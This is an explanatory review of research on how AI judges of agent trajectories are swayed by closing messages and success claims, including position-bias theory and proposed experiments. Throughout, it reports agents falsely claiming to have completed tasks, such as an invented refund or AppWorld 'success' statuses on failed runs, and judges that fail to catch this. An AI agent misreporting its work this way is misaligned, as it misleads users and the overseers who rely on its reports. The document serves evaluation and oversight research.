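# How closing turns and agents' success claims sway AI judges of long agent runs

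## How an AI judge reads an agent's run, and when the ending weighs too much

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to do things like look up a record, edit a file or click through a web page. It reads each result before choosing its next step. People can check whether the agent did what the user asked by reading the record of the run, but this is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, do it instead. Agents usually end a run by telling the user what they did. This message can be wrong, and the judge may read it along with the rest of the record. If the judge relies on it too heavily, an agent that failed but reports success will pass, and the mistake carries over into published success rates and the training of later agents.

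### The record of a run

The full record of a run is its trajectory (some authors write "transcript" or "trace"). Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, write the trajectory of a web-browsing agent as a sequence

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where each o is an observation (what the browser shows), each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning that the agent gives for that action. For an agent that deals with customers, the request stands at the front and the agent's last reply at the end.

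In an invented run at an online shop's support desk, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent calls a lookup tool, which returns an order for one $60 kettle, eligible for a refund. The agent then calls the refund tool, but the call returns an error because the payment service did not respond, and no money moves. The agent does not try again. It writes to the customer, "Your $60 refund has gone through and should reach your card within five days," and the run ends.

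This trajectory contains a request, two actions, two tool results and a final message. If the agent had commented on its progress between the calls, those comments would count as narration, which is the agent's own prose rather than its actions or the tool results. The end state is the condition of the shop's database when the run stops. It is not part of the trajectory, and in this case the database contains no refund. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The agent may close by announcing that it has booked the flight, but what counts as the outcome is whether the database actually holds a reservation.

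*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run like the kettle refund a false success, meaning that the agent says it completed the task but the environment shows it did not. In an honest failure, the agent fails the task and uses its final message to admit this or hand the customer over to a human. Overclaiming is broader and covers any report of work that the agent's trajectory shows it did not do. For example, an agent overclaims if it fixes a bug and says it ran the tests when the trajectory contains no test run, even if the fix works.

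### What the judge receives and returns

A program first turns the trajectory into input for the judge. This input, called the judge's view, varies a great deal. One judge that Lù and colleagues tested gets the agent's reasoning and actions plus the last state of the browser. Another gets only a summary, written by a separate language model, of how the pages changed from step to step. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, built four views of runs in which agents work with hospital records. The narrowest contains the task and the final answer. The second adds the agent's tool calls, the third adds the record system's responses, and the widest adds the agent's reasoning.

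Judges' outputs also vary. Advani asked for a true-or-false verdict on whether the agent completed the task, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ghafouri's judges also named the step at which the run went wrong and the type of error. The judge that works from page summaries gives a rating from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as success.

Developers use verdicts mainly to evaluate agents and to train them. In evaluation, the share of runs that pass becomes the agent's success rate. Hand-written rules can do this job when a task has one checkable answer, but they are brittle. Lù and colleagues found that the official rules of the web benchmarks they studied passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule required the exact words "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the park's name. In training, verdicts serve as a reward or as a filter on the runs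 that a model learns from.

### Why the ending deserves some weight

A judge that pays special attention to the end of a run is, up to a point, doing the right thing. In many tasks the end state decides success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, compute the reward for a run as

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the database at the end matches the one correct final database, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the user needed. The formula does not include how the agent got there. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate everyday apps, also relies on the state the agent leaves behind. Its tests check for task completion and for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

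Later steps can also cancel earlier ones. If the support agent had tried the refund again and the second call had worked, the first error would hardly matter. A judge that gave every entry in the record equal weight would misjudge such a run.

The final message deserves attention in its own right because it is what the user reads. The simulated customers in Yao and colleagues' tests cannot see the agent's exchanges with its tools, and most real customers cannot either. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and know how much she would save under two options. The agent earns the reward only if the figures 54.04 and 41.64 both appear in its messages. An agent that changed the database correctly but didn't tell her these amounts would rightly fail.

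The ending alone is still not enough to judge a run. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn full reward even if it issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent combines several graders. A language model assesses whether the agent explained the resolution clearly, and a separate grader checks whether the database lists the refund as "processed".

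### When the ending weighs too much

A judge should give the closing message some weight. It gives too much if changing only the text of that message changes its verdict, even though the correct verdict stays the same.

In the kettle run, one would replace the last message with "I could not issue the refund because the payment service did not respond, so I am passing you to a colleague." The customer has no refund in either version, so the correct verdict on whether the agent completed the refund is "no" both times. A judge that fails the honest version but passes the confident one has given the agent's closing claim more weight than the error two lines above it.

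The test applies only when the wording of the agent's message cannot change the correct verdict. In the water-bottle task, the user asked for the figure 54.04, so a judge would be right to change its verdict if someone deleted that figure from the message. Similarly, a judge instructed to give credit for an honest handover should score the two versions of the kettle run differently.

Advani ran a small version of this experiment. He took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite each closing message in the style of a confident agent reporting success, leaving the tool calls and reward unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs (24%) whose original message explicitly admitted failure. The sample is small. It also lacks a comparison with a neutral rewording, so a few of the flips may come from the rewriting itself rather than the claim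 of success. A judge can give different verdicts on two readings of the same text, so a single flip is weak evidence and the rate over many pairs matters more.

A flip like this could have two causes. A position effect is a change in the verdict caused by where text appears in the judge's input, when the text itself stays the same. A claim effect is a change in the verdict caused by what the agent asserts, when its actions and their results stay the same. One could test for a position effect in the kettle run by moving the sentence about the refund, word for word, from the last message to an earlier one and seeing whether the judge becomes less likely to pass the run. One could test for a claim effect by leaving the message in place and changing what it asserts.

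In ordinary runs the claim of success comes last, so its effect is easy to confuse with the effect of its position. Advani's rewriting keeps the message last in both versions, which isolates the effect of the claim in that position but doesn't show whether the same sentence would have swayed the judge less earlier in the run. He also tried deleting the closing message, but this mixes the two effects because it both removes the claim and leaves a tool result at the end of the record. The distinction matters when repairing a judge, because rearranging the record can help against a position effect but leaves a false claim in view.

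Claims outside the final message can also mislead a judge. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its own reasoning and passed the run. The claim looks very much like the cause, but this is only an anecdote, and confirming it would require running the judge again with the statement removed.

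A judge that sees only the request and the final message is a separate case, since it has nothing to weigh the message against. If the kettle refund had worked and the agent had written the same sentence, such a judge would have received the same input, so no instruction to be careful could help it tell the two runs apart. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this on a simulated refund desk by making a single edit to a correct run, such as removing the eligibility check before a refund, and comparing the verdicts on the two versions. On four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, a judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Ghafouri got the same result with six judges on hospital tasks. Given only the task and the final answer, they could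 not separate faulty runs from correct ones when the answer was the same, and under the plainest instruction they flagged 56% of the correct runs. These mistakes come from the judge's limited input and do not show that a judge with the full record would trust the ending too much.

### Two biases with similar names

Research on language-model judges mostly uses "position bias" to mean a preference for the first or second of two answers being compared, rather than too much weight on the end of a run. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested for it by showing a judge two similar answers to a question, then again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in under 24% and favoured the first answer in 75%. These are old models, and the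 effect can be much smaller in newer ones. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken-dialogue systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the answer at the top by 4.74%. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that models were more resistant to this bias, and to the others it tested, when they reasoned before answering.

A judge of a single trajectory is not comparing two answers, so these figures do not apply to it. Most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested also tended to favor the first answer, while the concern with trajectories is that judges give too much weight to the ending.

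The term "recency bias" can also mislead. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, use it for a preference for answers labelled with a recent date, which has nothing to do with an answer's place in the record. They told the judge that one answer was written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it carried the new date and 42% when it carried the old one. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges, and on creative writing the shift ranged from 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates when it explained its choices. This matters for trajectories too, because it suggests that a judge's explanation is a poor guide to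 what influenced its verdict, and that one has to change the text and see whether the verdict changes.

### How to count a judge's mistakes

Suppose an agent handles 100 requests. It succeeds on 60 and fails on 40, and a judge reads all 100 runs.

| | Judge says "success" | Judge says "failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Run failed | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The true-pass rate is the share of successful runs that the judge calls successful, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that it calls successful, here 16 of 40, or 40%. False successes raise this rate. The catch rate is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags as faulty, here 24 of 40, or 60%. When "faulty" means "failed", as in the table, the catch rate and the false-pass rate add up to 100%. Elsewhere they may not, because a run can be faulty without failing, for example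 if it skips a required check but still reaches the right end state.

Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, here 54 of 70, or 77%. It depends on how many of the judged runs succeeded. Lù and colleagues report that no judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. The share of failed runs that a judge passed can't be calculated from precision alone.

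AUROC applies when the judge returns a score rather than just a yes or no. It is the probability that a random run of one class, such as successes, scores higher than a random run of the other. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything lower means the judge tends to rank the runs in the wrong order. For example, suppose three successful runs have completion scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two failed runs have 0.7 and 0.3. The success scores higher in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If a more confident closing message raises the first failed run's score from 0.7 to 0.95, that run outranks all three successes. Only three of the six pairs are then ranked correctly, and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

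Papers in this field use "recall" for two opposite quantities. Lù and colleagues use it for the true-pass rate, the share of successful runs that the judge recognises. Mohammadi uses it for the catch rate, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and Advani likewise counts the false successes that a detector recovers. A judge that passed every run would have 100% recall in the first sense and 0% in the second.

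A judge can look accurate if we see only the share of faulty runs it flags or only the share of correct runs it flags. In Mohammadi's study, a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 of the correct ones. He therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share it flags among the correct runs from which the faulty ones were made. This judge scored about −0.01.

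## Whether later text weighs more because it comes later

The false sentence about the refund comes last in the kettle run, and a language model may rely more on the last part of its input than on the rest, whatever that part contains. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of the internal workings of language models and of how well they find facts in long inputs. Few studies test judges directly, and the relevant ones do not show that the end of a run gets extra weight because of its position.

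### How a transformer can favour some positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers or contain transformer layers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's list with a weighted average of the lists that token can draw on. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list, so each earlier token's influence on a verdict depends on how much it has contributed to that list.

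Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This favours the start of the input. Suppose there are three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. After one layer, the last token's representation is an equal mix of all three. The second layer averages representations that are already mixed. The first token's representation still contains only the first token, and the second token's is half first token, so the first token's share of the last representation rises to 61%, against 28% for the second token and 11% for the last token itself. A third layer raises the first token's share to 79%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, that in a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share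 approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

Position encodings, which give the model information about word order, often push the other way. One of them, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, so that every extra token of distance multiplies the weight by about e^(−m), where m sets the strength of the decay. Rotary encoding (RoPE), another popular method, can also weaken attention over distance, but much more gently. Wu and colleagues worked out what happens when ALiBi and the causal mask act together. After t layers, the weight on a token x places back is roughly proportional to

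C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

The first factor counts the routes by which information can travel from that token through the layers. It grows with distance, while the second factor shrinks. Their product peaks at x* = t / (e^m − 1), where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the decay. With 30 layers, the peak lies about 285 tokens back when m = 0.1 and about 46 tokens back when m = 0.5. Stronger decay moves the peak towards the end of the input, and more layers move it towards the start.

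Residual connections also favour the end. They add the result of each attention step to the token's existing list instead of replacing that list, so a token keeps much of its own content. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, write one layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A contains the attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the share that comes from attention. Setting λ to ½ in the three-token example changes the shares after two layers to 32%, 24% and 44%. The last token now contributes most and the middle one least.

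Real models often show this U shape, with early and late tokens having more influence than those in between. Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in each input token would affect the predicted next token in ten pretrained transformers with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Their formula's curves differed from the measured ones by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only account, which assigns nearly all influence to the first token. However, their main tests used inputs of only 256 tokens, and they leave open how this kind of influence relates to the accuracy of a model's answers.

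Training data also affects which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up the label of an item in a list of eight. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the networks did not develop a U-shaped curve, and deeper ones favoured the start more. When the answer always came first or last in training, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, while a network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the start. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) summarises a related argument that models learn to favour the end because recent information is the most useful in their training text. On this argument, tasks that require recall of the whole input would instead combine with the causal mask to favour the start.

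These forces compete, so we can't predict from a model's design whether it will give more weight to the start or the end of a text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some models favour the start and others strongly favour the end.

### What tests with long inputs show

*Lost in the Middle*, by Liu and colleagues, made the U-shaped curve well known. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance*, accuracy was highest when the answer was at the very beginning or end. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, which are now several generations old.

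In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) repeated the test with ten documents and 800 questions. A transformer with 2.8 billion parameters was 5.2 percentage points more accurate with the right document at the start than in the middle, and 7.5 points more accurate with it at the end than in the middle. Two Mamba models of similar size, which carry a running state through the text instead of using attention, were no more accurate with the document at the start than in the middle, but were 7.7 and 10.5 points more accurate with it at the end. These models are small and old by current standards. Three larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were also 4 to 8 points more accurate with the document at the start than in the middle.

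The layout of the prompt could change the curve as much as the type of model did. In a smaller test on 200 questions, a Mamba model's advantage at the end fell from 7 points under the standard layout to 1 point when the question appeared only before the documents. A different template cut the transformer's advantage at the start from 7 points to half a point. A judge's bias may likewise depend on whether the grading instructions come before or after the trajectory, although Behera and colleagues tested factual questions rather than verdicts.

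*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that position bias depends on how much of the model's context window the input fills (the window is the most text the model can take in at once). The dip in the middle is pronounced while the input fills up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the start fades and models favour information closer to the end. If this holds for judges, a judge with a 128,000-token window would favour the end of a 100,000-token trajectory, while a judge with a million-token window would favour both the start and the end over the middle.

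More recent results are mixed. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of how well models use a person's long history, found that accuracy was often lower for evidence of middling age than for very recent or very old evidence. But the old evidence had probably come up repeatedly, so its age was not the only difference. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread the parts of a request over different regions of a 16,000-token input and found that their position made little difference to how gpt-oss-120b responded.

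Some new designs also drop the features the theory depends on. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window that uses no position encoding and replaces most of its standard attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size state. The paper states that large models usually use the end of their input better than the beginning. Its experiments do not test this, because they use models with about one million parameters, and in one case the preference was for the beginning. A brief search found no study that tests a leading 2026 model by moving evidence to different positions in its input.

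Even a strong preference for the end would not fully explain a wrong verdict on the kettle run. The tool error comes right before the agent's closing message, so a judge that makes the best use of recent text should notice the error too. Position is a better explanation when the decisive evidence comes much earlier, for example when a test fails at step 40 of 90 and the agent never returns to it. The judge may then miss the failure because it is in the middle of the run, even if it doesn't especially trust the closing message.

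### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Some developers save money by feeding many items through one conversation, so the judge reads its own earlier verdicts before it reaches the next item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts influence the new one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. Each model judged an item either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split, and each condition ran ten times.

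In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common verdict differed from the one it gave in a fresh conversation. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where a model's answers already varied as on items where it always gave the same answer. Five earlier turns had about the same effect as fifty. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

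He also tested position directly. In a conversation with 50 earlier turns, he placed five "no"-heavy turns at the start, at the end, or spread throughout, and made the other 45 an even mix of "yes" and "no". GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B then judged 21 pieces of code. The share of "no" verdicts differed from that in a fresh conversation by 36 percentage points with the "no"-heavy turns at the start, 39 with them at the end and 38 with them spread out. These differences between placements were well within what chance could produce. The paper's formula and prose are inconsistent about whether the verdicts moved towards "no" or away from it, so only the size of the shift is safe to use.

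Temkit concludes that position does not matter, but his control results weaken the test. On the same code items, 50 evenly mixed turns with no slanted block shifted the verdicts by 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 for Llama 3.2 3B, an average of about 38. The 45 mixed turns in the position test could therefore account for the whole shift in all three placements. The five slanted turns may have had no effect, in which case moving them would change nothing. When he filled the history with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shifts fell to 5 and 18 points. Placing the slanted turns among such questions would be a more sensitive test.

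In another of his experiments, three models judged 21 items in a row, sorted from clearly good to clearly bad. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% by the time they reached the clearly bad items. An unbiased judge would produce much the same rise because the items got worse, so the rise isn't by itself evidence that verdicts drift as a conversation goes on. When good and bad items alternated, no such trend appeared.

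These experiments concern the judge's past verdicts on other items. An agent's closing message is part of the run the judge has to assess and may contain real information about it, so a judge could ignore the order of its past verdicts and still give that message too much weight.

### Violations at the end that judges miss

One observation about agent runs is evidence against a preference for later text. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that asks judges to pick the better trajectory in each of 1,171 pairs. In 51 of the pairs, the main issue is whether the agent handles refusals properly. The scoring rule takes the worst safety outcome in the run, so one violation in the last turn should give a trajectory a poor score however well the earlier turns went. They report that judges often failed to penalise a final violation that followed a series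 of successful, harmless turns, which they call "compliance inertia".

If judges gave the last step extra weight, they should rarely miss such a violation, so the observation counts against a general rule that the ending matters most. But Wang and colleagues describe it only in words and give no rate. The general-purpose language models they tested as judges scored between 41% and 85% on the 51 safety pairs, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored highest. These figures mix several kinds of error. For example, judges also preferred agents that declined a request because they lacked the tools over agents that declined because the request was unsafe. At least half of the safety trajectories had four turns or fewer, so long harmless openings cannot have been common.

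It is also unclear whether the violation's late position caused the mistake. A judge that rates a run on its overall impression would give little weight to one bad turn among many good ones, wherever the bad turn came. Testing this would require moving the violation to an earlier turn, keeping the same number of harmless turns around it, and checking whether judges catch it more often.

The pairwise format adds another difficulty because the two trajectories can share much of their text. In an example that Wang and colleagues print, both contain the same long stretch of help with faulty hospital tablets before the user asks for a script to switch off a badge check. Those harmless turns cannot by themselves make one trajectory look better than the other. A judge that picks the wrong one in a pair like this may have read the ending closely and preferred the agent that complied.

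The same benchmark contains a second case in which judges seem to give later text too little weight. When a user changed the request partway through a run, weak judges often gave more credit for completing the original plan than for following the new instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that these judges reward completed tool calls even when they no longer serve the user's purpose. If so, signs of success anywhere in a run can mislead a judge, and the final message may do so for a similar reason.

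### An experiment that would separate position from claim

A brief search found no study that shuffles the turns of an agent's run or compares how well early and late turns predict a judge's verdict. The comparison alone would not show whether later text weighs more because of its position, since late turns often decide success and so should predict even a perfect judge's verdict.

A two-by-two experiment would be more informative. The judge would see failed runs like the kettle run, each shown as a log of actions and tool results with one message from the agent placed before or after it. In the message, the agent would either claim success ("Your $60 refund has gone through") or say something neutral ("You asked about a refund for your $60 kettle"). The log and the correct verdict would be the same in all four versions of a run.

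The message should carry the label "the agent's closing message" in both places. Without the label, putting the message at the front would make the agent appear to announce the refund before looking up the order, and the judge might dismiss the claim for that reason. Moving the message to the front would also leave the tool error as the last thing the judge reads. A filler line of the same length in the message's old place would keep the error at the same distance from the end.

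The results might look like this, with invented false-pass rates:

| | Neutral message | Claim of success | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message before the log | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Message after the log | 22% | 46% | 24 points |
| Effect of moving it to the end | 2 points | 14 points | |

In this example, the false claim misleads the judge in both positions, but its effect is twice as large at the end (24 points) as at the front (12 points). The difference, 12 points, is the interaction, which measures how much the claim's effect grows when it comes last. If the claim added 24 points in both positions, the interaction would be zero, and moving the message to the front would not reduce the claim's effect. If moving either message to the end raised the pass rate by the same amount, the position effect would not depend on what the agent claimed.

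Testing the same four versions of successful runs would show whether moving the message also makes the judge reject good work. If moving it lowered both the false-pass rate and the true-pass rate by 14 points, it would mostly have made the judge stricter.

A brief search found no study that has run this experiment. Advani's rewriting of honest failures comes closest, but it covers only the bottom row and has no neutral message. A full version would also need many more runs than his 50. If each of the four cells used different runs, it would take roughly 430 runs per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point interaction above at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same runs in all four cells would normally reduce that number.

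## How a confident closing message changes the verdict

Researchers have tested the effect of what an agent claims more directly than the effect of where the claim appears. Most of the evidence comes from Advani, who collected thousands of customer-service runs, picked out the failed runs that ended with a confident claim of success, and tested whether five judges could tell them from real successes. The judges did little better than guessing. He concludes that the judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the task was completed. One small experiment supports this directly, but most of his comparisons would look much the same if the judges were reacting to something else in the runs.

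### Finding the false successes

The runs come from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that succeeded τ-bench and covers airline, retail and telecom tasks. Eight models produced them: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. After removing damaged records, Advani had 9,876 runs. The benchmark's own program had compared the end state of each run with the correct one, passing 8,146 runs and failing 1,730.

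He sorted the failures by the wording of their final messages, using two lists of text patterns. The first matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been", "you're all set" or a refund with a dollar amount. The second matches admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" or "transferring you to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if its final message matches only the first list, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

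| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The patterns are crude. Any message containing "has been" counts as a claim of completion, so "Your request has been declined" would count as one. "Shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure, although an agent that asks for permission has neither finished the task nor admitted that it can't.

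To check the labels, Advani drew 200 failures, 100 from each of the two main classes. A human reader who had not yet seen the labels agreed with 183 of them (91.5%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two readers always agree, was 0.86. GPT-5's labels, based on the same definitions, matched the human's on 83.5%. In 11 of the 17 cases where the human's label differed from the patterns' label, the human thought the message was ambiguous.

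The check left out the 361 runs that the patterns had already marked as ambiguous. If all of those were false successes, the overall share of false successes among failures would rise from 36% to 56%. The reader also classified how each run closed, so the high agreement shows that the patterns capture the tone of a message well, but not whether the action the agent claimed actually happened.

### How often failures ended in a claim of success

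In airline and retail, the agent appeared to claim success at the end of nearly half of the failed runs, or about 10% of all runs in each domain. In telecom, this happened in only 15 of 4,050 runs.

Advani notes that only the agent can change the records in airline and retail, while in telecom the simulated customer can also act and can check whether the agent's fix worked. This may discourage false claims or expose them before the run ends. He treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one such domain. The labeling patterns also rely heavily on words about orders, bookings and refunds, so they could miss a false assurance that a phone "should work now". But a message like that would fall in the ambiguous class, which held only 18% of telecom failures, so vocabulary can't explain the whole difference.

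The models varied just as widely. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These are shares of each model's failures, so a model that rarely fails could have a high share and still mislead few customers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies, but this did not help. In the false successes that Advani inspected, the reasoning contained arguments that the requested action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

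Advani then looked for the same behaviour in AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, where labels do not depend on prose. When an AppWorld agent finishes, it can write a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, and the benchmark's tests show whether the status is right. The released data contain 8,190 runs by four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder). Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they reported a status, so he kept only the other two, which sometimes wrote "fail".

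Those two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). The share ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. It was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%), and higher in the music app (94.5%) than in the shopping app (65%). Advani suggests that an agent can more plausibly claim to have finished a task that mostly involves reading information than one that requires placing an order.

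The 75.8% leaves out 1,042 runs in the two designs that stopped without writing a status. If all of them failed, false successes would make up about 49% of failures, close to the airline and retail figures. The agents in these two designs declared success 2,014 times and were wrong 71% of the time. The models are now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But they show that false success is not just a product of the word patterns used on τ²-bench.

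### How well the judges spotted them

For the main test, Advani took roughly 300 runs from τ²-bench: about 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures. He showed each judge the full trajectory and combined its verdict and confidence into a failure score, where a confident "no" scored near 1 and a confident "yes" near 0. The AUROC here measures how well these scores separate false successes from true ones.

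With this plain prompt, o3-mini scored 0.48, GPT-4o 0.49, Llama 3.3 70B 0.53, DeepSeek-R1 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.58. A judge that guessed would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 19 out of 20 tests with groups of this size, so none of the five was clearly better than chance. No judge scored above 0.65 with Advani's other prompts and views.

These results show that the judges could not separate the two kinds of run, but not how many false successes the judges passed. A judge would score 0.5 whether it passed every run or failed every run with the same confidence. For comparison, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, report a false-pass rate of 17.3% on the original τ-bench, which works out at nine of about 52 failed runs. Their judge had only 7 billion parameters. They attribute the false passes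 to the agents' polished narration but did not test the effect of changing it.

### Confident failures and honest ones

Advani bases his explanation for the poor scores mainly on a comparison of wording. He averaged each judge's failure scores separately for runs that closed with an admission and runs that closed with an assertion. For GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, the average failure score was 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs with admissions. He reads this gap as a sign that judges see a run as more complete when the agent sounds confident.

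However, the gap alone can't show that judges trust confident words too much. The gap is between different runs, and the assertive group can include true successes, which should get low failure scores. Suppose all 105 true successes closed with an assertion, and a perfect judge gave each of them 0 and every failed run 1. The assertive group, with its 95 false successes, would average about 0.47, and the honest failures would average 1. Even this perfect judge would show a gap of about 0.53, larger than any that Advani measured.

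Comparing false successes with honest failures avoids this problem, because both groups failed. A perfect judge would give every run in both groups the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Across all 25 combinations of five judges and five prompts or views, Advani found values between 0.18 and 0.30. This means that when a false success was paired with an honest failure, the judge rated the honest failure as worse in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. That difference is far too large to be chance, but Advani's description of the judges as "systematically anti-correlated with truth" is too strong, because both groups failed the task.

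The wording of the final message cannot be the whole reason. Five of the 25 combinations left out the closing message, and another five left out everything the agent wrote to the customer. In all ten, honest failures still looked worse than false claims of success. The rest of the record must therefore contain signs that distinguish the two, which might lie in what the agent did. An agent that gives up has often had a tool refuse its request, stopped before changing anything, or transferred the customer to a human. An agent that wrongly reports success may have made a change that looks fine in the log but is not the one the task required.

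Another of Advani's checks supports the same conclusion. When he removed explicit admissions from the honest failures, the AUROC stayed between 0.14 and 0.32. He argues from this that the result does not come from how he labelled the runs. It also weakens his own explanation, because the judges still rated honest failures as worse even without the plainest admissions. Confident claims in the other group could still have contributed to the difference.

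For the AppWorld runs, Advani showed three judges only the sequence of calls that the agent made to the apps, with no closing prose. He asked whether the agent completed its task in 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The right answer was "no" for all 200 runs, so a perfect judge would again have an AUROC of 0.5. With the plainest prompt, the AUROC was 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Llama 3.3 70B. Advani counts this as another failure to detect false success, but these scores don't measure how many failures the judges missed.

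They do show that two of the three judges rated honest failures as less complete even without a final sentence to read. Advani suggests that judges take a long, complicated series of calls as a sign of success. That fits the hardest tasks, where false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34. On the easiest tasks, honest failures were longer, averaging 37 calls to false successes' 23, so favoring length would have led the judges to rate honest failures higher.

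### True reports of wrong actions

Some of the 616 false successes on τ²-bench may contain no false statement. Suppose the customer in the kettle run asks for the money back on her card, but the agent issues store credit and writes, "Your $60 refund has been issued as store credit." The run fails because the database does not match the correct one. The patterns then count it as a false success because the message contains "has been", even though the message is true.

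Advani defines a false success on this benchmark as a claim about an action that did not occur. However, he labels runs using only the failed outcome and the wording of the message, without comparing the claim with the tool results. His examples are clear cases, such as an airline agent that reports a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. He does not say how many of the 616 are like that and how many describe a real but wrong action. AppWorld's status field is less ambiguous because an agent that writes "success" is making a claim about the whole task, so the claim is wrong whenever the task has failed.

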